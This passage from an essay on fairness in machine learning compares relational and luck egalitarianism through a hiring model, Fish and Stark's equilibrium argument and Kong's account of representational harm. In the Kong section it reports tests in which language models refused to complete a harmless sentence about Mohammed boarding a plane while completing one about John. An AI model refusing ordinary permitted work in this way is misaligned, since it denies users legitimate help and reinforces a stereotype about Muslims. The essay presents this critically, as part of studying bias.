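Nationality raises a similar difficulty. A poor farmer in one country and a rich accountant in another may never deal with each other, so it is unclear how they relate as superior and inferior. Anderson replies in part that a global economy makes them fellow workers, and that everyone has humanitarian duties to relieve famine and disease. These duties require far less than closing the income gaps that Milanovic measured.

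It is also hard to say how much parity equal standing requires in a particular decision. Anderson thinks income inequality matters less once everyone has enough to function as an equal, and more where money easily buys status or political influence. If the 60 Reds whom the employer rejects find other respected work, the 60 to 40 split may not harm anyone's standing. But if the same rates applied at each of four promotions, Blues would end up with about five of every six senior posts, which looks much more like a hierarchy.

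The principle doesn't determine what the rate at each stage should be. Anderson also wants careers to be open to talents, and the perfect predictor is consistent with that. For low-paid workers, she proposes better education, investment that makes their jobs more productive, and more appreciation of their work. A relational egalitarian employer might therefore start by training Reds for promotion, and use a parity rule only if the ranking persisted.

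### Equal offers in a hiring market

Anderson's view is hard to state mathematically. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, define one extreme kind of unfairness rather than equal relations themselves, and show that the standard metrics fail to prevent it.

In their model, a firm needs a worker and a candidate needs a job, and each has a payoff of −1 if that need goes unmet. The firm offers a wage w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts,

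candidate's payoff = w − 1

firm's payoff = 2 − w

The two payoffs always add up to 1. At w = 1 the candidate breaks even, and at w = 1.5 the candidate and the firm split the gain equally. If the candidate refuses, both turn to the rest of the market, where the candidate gets some other wage and the firm pays some other price for a worker.

The firm's offer depends on what both sides think would happen after a refusal. Fish and Stark use a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs need to be right only about events that actually occur. A pair who reach agreement never see the rest of the market, so they can be wrong about it indefinitely. The table gives two such equilibria for the same candidate, assuming the firm expects any replacement to cost at least as much.

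| | Both think the candidate has poor alternatives | Both think the candidate has good alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Wage they expect the candidate could get elsewhere | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Firm's offer, which the candidate accepts | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Candidate's payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm's payoff | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The candidate is equally productive in both columns, and other firms might pay 1.5 in both. In the first column, the candidate takes the bad offer and never finds out whether they would. If every firm shares the low opinion, they will all make low offers, and the opinion will become true.

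Fish and Stark call an equilibrium blatantly unfair if one side gets a payoff of zero or less even though another equilibrium would give both sides a positive payoff. The first column meets this definition. Now suppose the firm treats all 100 Blues and all 100 Reds equally badly by offering each of them 0.5. Since everyone gets the same offer and is equally productive, the firm satisfies statistical parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and individual fairness. It also does not discriminate in either of the ways economists usually study, because it does not dislike Reds or act on a real difference in productivity between the groups.

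An auditor cannot detect the problem from the offers alone. If the same firm offers everyone 0.5 but candidates know that other firms pay 1.5, they will all refuse and take the better wage. The offers are identical in the two markets, but only one market leaves candidates worse off than they need to be. Fish and Stark conclude that unfairness can be a property of a whole market, including people's beliefs, and not just of one firm's classifier.

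This shows convincingly that the metrics are not sufficient for fair treatment, but it does less to show that we need relational equality to explain why. The definition of blatant unfairness uses payoffs, and Fish and Stark acknowledge that a rule guaranteeing each person a large enough share of the gain would also exclude the bad equilibrium. A luck egalitarian can object to that equilibrium too, because the candidate with a payoff of −0.5 did nothing to deserve less than an identical candidate with 0.5. The example with equal offers also contains no hierarchy between Blues and Reds, since the inferior party is anyone who needs a job.

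The model also assumes that the firm and the candidate know each other's payoffs, agree on what counts as an acceptable payoff, bargain only once, and cannot change the rules. Fish and Stark consider the assumption about rules a serious restriction, since the most powerful people in a market are often those who can change its rules. Oddly, their definition also makes a wage of 0.5 blatantly unfair even if the firm correctly believes that the candidate has no better option, because in another equilibrium the firm wrongly believes that the candidate has good options and pays more. They reply that the right remedy may be to improve the market, not to deceive the firm.

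Scarcity matters even more for the comparison between Blues and Reds. In the basic model, the firm gains from every candidate it hires. Fish and Stark also consider a firm that is the only employer and has a fixed number of jobs, which they call the natural setting for group metrics. If this firm fills all its jobs at an acceptable wage, the result can never be blatantly unfair on their definition, because one more person can get a job only if someone else loses theirs. But suppose the firm has 100 jobs and 200 equally productive applicants, and hires all 100 Blues and no Reds. That outcome passes their test, although it is a very clear case of hierarchy and violates statistical parity. Fish and Stark accept that preventing blatant unfairness may not be enough to prevent racial discrimination. A relational egalitarian therefore still has a use for group comparisons, at least where jobs are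 scarce.

### Harms of representation

Kong agrees with Anderson that equality concerns relations, but argues that fairness in machine learning also needs distributive equality. Kong uses the distinction between allocative and representational harm, which Kate Crawford and colleagues popularised in 2017. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm when it portrays or classifies the group's members in ways that reinforce the group's subordination. Kong describes four kinds of representational harm and connects each mainly to one of Anderson's hierarchies.

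| Kind of harm | Example | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Software translates "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English as "He is a doctor" | Esteem |
| Demeaning | South Korean language models, asked for a murder story with a Pakistani and a Canadian, consistently make the Pakistani the culprit | Esteem |
| Erasing | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns mostly heterosexual weddings | Standing |
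| Reifying (treating a social category as natural and fixed) | Airport scanners with only a male and a female setting single out nonbinary travellers for extra checks | Standing |

The translation software does not accept or reject anyone, so there is no acceptance rate to compare. Kong argues that software that keeps presenting doctors as men is harmful even in a country where most doctors are men, because it supports the expectation that men should hold such positions.

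Someone who prefers distributive principles could propose distributing respect equally, like any other good. Kong answers that esteem is a relation people share and cannot divide, and that the only reason to want equal respect is the relational idea that people are moral equals. Some attempts to distribute portrayal equally have gone badly. A developer can make an image generator depict equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned criminals without improving how it depicts either group. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated an image of an Asian Nazi soldier after the company tried to diversify its images. Kong also cites tests from the same year in which language models refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but readily completed one about John by having him fly to Hawaii. The refusals avoided a harmful answer but preserved the association between Muslim names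 and terrorism.

Kong therefore recommends changes throughout a system's development:

- People from affected groups can help to collect the data. In Masakhane, a project to improve translation for African languages, more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries gathered and checked texts.
- Developers can ask who might be harmed before they build anything, and teach users to question the results.
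- Designers can show users several possible answers, or a story from another group's point of view, instead of one apparently neutral output.
- Companies can keep collecting complaints after release and revise the system.

The two harms can also overlap in translation. If software garbles a job applicant's CV when translating it from Igbo into German, the applicant may not get the job. In another of Kong's cases, gay and transgender video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software had marked their harmless videos as adult content and cost them advertising income. If YouTube had repaid the money but kept the labels, it would have remedied the allocative harm but not the insult.

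The combined framework is good for identifying what an audit of selection rates misses, but less helpful to an employer deciding what those rates should be. Kong regards distributive and relational equality as equally fundamental, so it is unclear which should take priority when they conflict, for example when a parity rule gets more Reds hired but leads colleagues to doubt their ability. The distributive half is also narrower than luck egalitarianism, because Kong is concerned with disadvantages that institutions impose on groups systematically and over long periods, not with isolated bad luck.

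### Standing as a matter of luck

Luck egalitarians can answer that standing is a good, and that people can lack it through no fault of their own. A Red woman whom shop assistants follow around has less standing than a Blue woman, and she did not choose this. Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version of this reply in *(Luck and Relational) Egalitarians of the World, Unite!*, arguing that we can analyse any objectionable unequal relation as an unequal distribution of some related social good. He proposes a theory that combines insights from luck and relational egalitarianism.

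Kong's point about the cake does not refute this. People cannot share out years of life either, yet some have more than others, and a luck egalitarian can regret the difference. The reply also repairs a weak step in the argument for parity. The 40 unqualified Blues and 60 unqualified Reds who went to bad schools had the same complaint, so there was no reason to count them by colour. If Reds also have lower standing because of their colour, each of them has a further complaint that no Blue shares. Each Red has this complaint as an individual, but we cannot describe it without mentioning the group.

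Once standing counts as one of the goods, the harder question is whether choice still matters. *Unjust Equal Relations* describes two versions of relational egalitarianism that Lippert-Rasmussen distinguished in 2018. A situation is just on the outcome version only if everyone relates as equals, and on the luck version only if nobody is inferior or superior to others through no responsibility of their own.

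On the luck version, the convert to Islam may be responsible for her lower standing, so the original problem returns. The outcome version protects her, but only by ignoring her choice. A luck egalitarian who adopts the outcome version has accepted Anderson's conclusion about standing and only restates it in terms of distribution. Making standing depend on responsibility also has other problems. *Unjust Equal Relations* considers whether a prudent person and a lazy one should not relate as equals, and argues that theories on which equal relations can be unjust give us a reason to grant some people less political power. Most egalitarians would see that as a reason to reject such theories.

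A more promising combination lets choice affect, within limits, who should have which job and income, but makes equal standing unconditional. Anderson herself does something similar. She would give a smoker treatment for lung cancer regardless of fault, but no compensation for the pleasures the illness takes away. In the same way, a Red who turned down a free training course would have no claim to the job it led to, but would still be entitled to respect from the people who got that job. This position is coherent, but the luck principle no longer explains the most distinctive wrong that Reds suffer.

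### One gap with different causes

The same gap is often wrong under both views, but for different reasons. The table applies both views to the employer who hires 60 of 100 Blues and 40 of 100 Reds.

| Cause of the gap | Luck egalitarian | Relational egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Poor schools in Red districts | Unjust, since children do not choose their schools. Blues from equally poor schools have the same complaint. | Unjust if the schools leave Reds unable to take part as equals, or if the gap marks Reds as inferior. |
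| Freely chosen careers | Just, if both groups had equally good options. | Just, unless the pattern gives Reds a lower rank in society. |
| Stereotypes that put Reds off training or lead employers to underrate them | Unjust, since Reds did not choose the stereotypes. | Unjust, and still unjust at equal hiring rates if the stereotypes persist. |

The views differ most about chosen careers. Threet points out in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that people can create inequalities of status unintentionally, by deciding what they value and whom they associate with. Suppose many Blues freely choose to become surgeons and many Reds freely choose to become gardeners, and people come to admire surgeons and therefore Blues. A luck egalitarian may think each gardener responsible for earning less than a surgeon. But a Red surgeon whom patients keep mistaking for the gardener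 did not choose that, and she has a complaint under either view. Hiring equal numbers of Blue and Red surgeons might help her, but it would mean rejecting Blues who had trained as surgeons and hiring Reds who preferred gardening. Treating gardeners with more respect would help both her and the gardeners without any surgeon losing a job.
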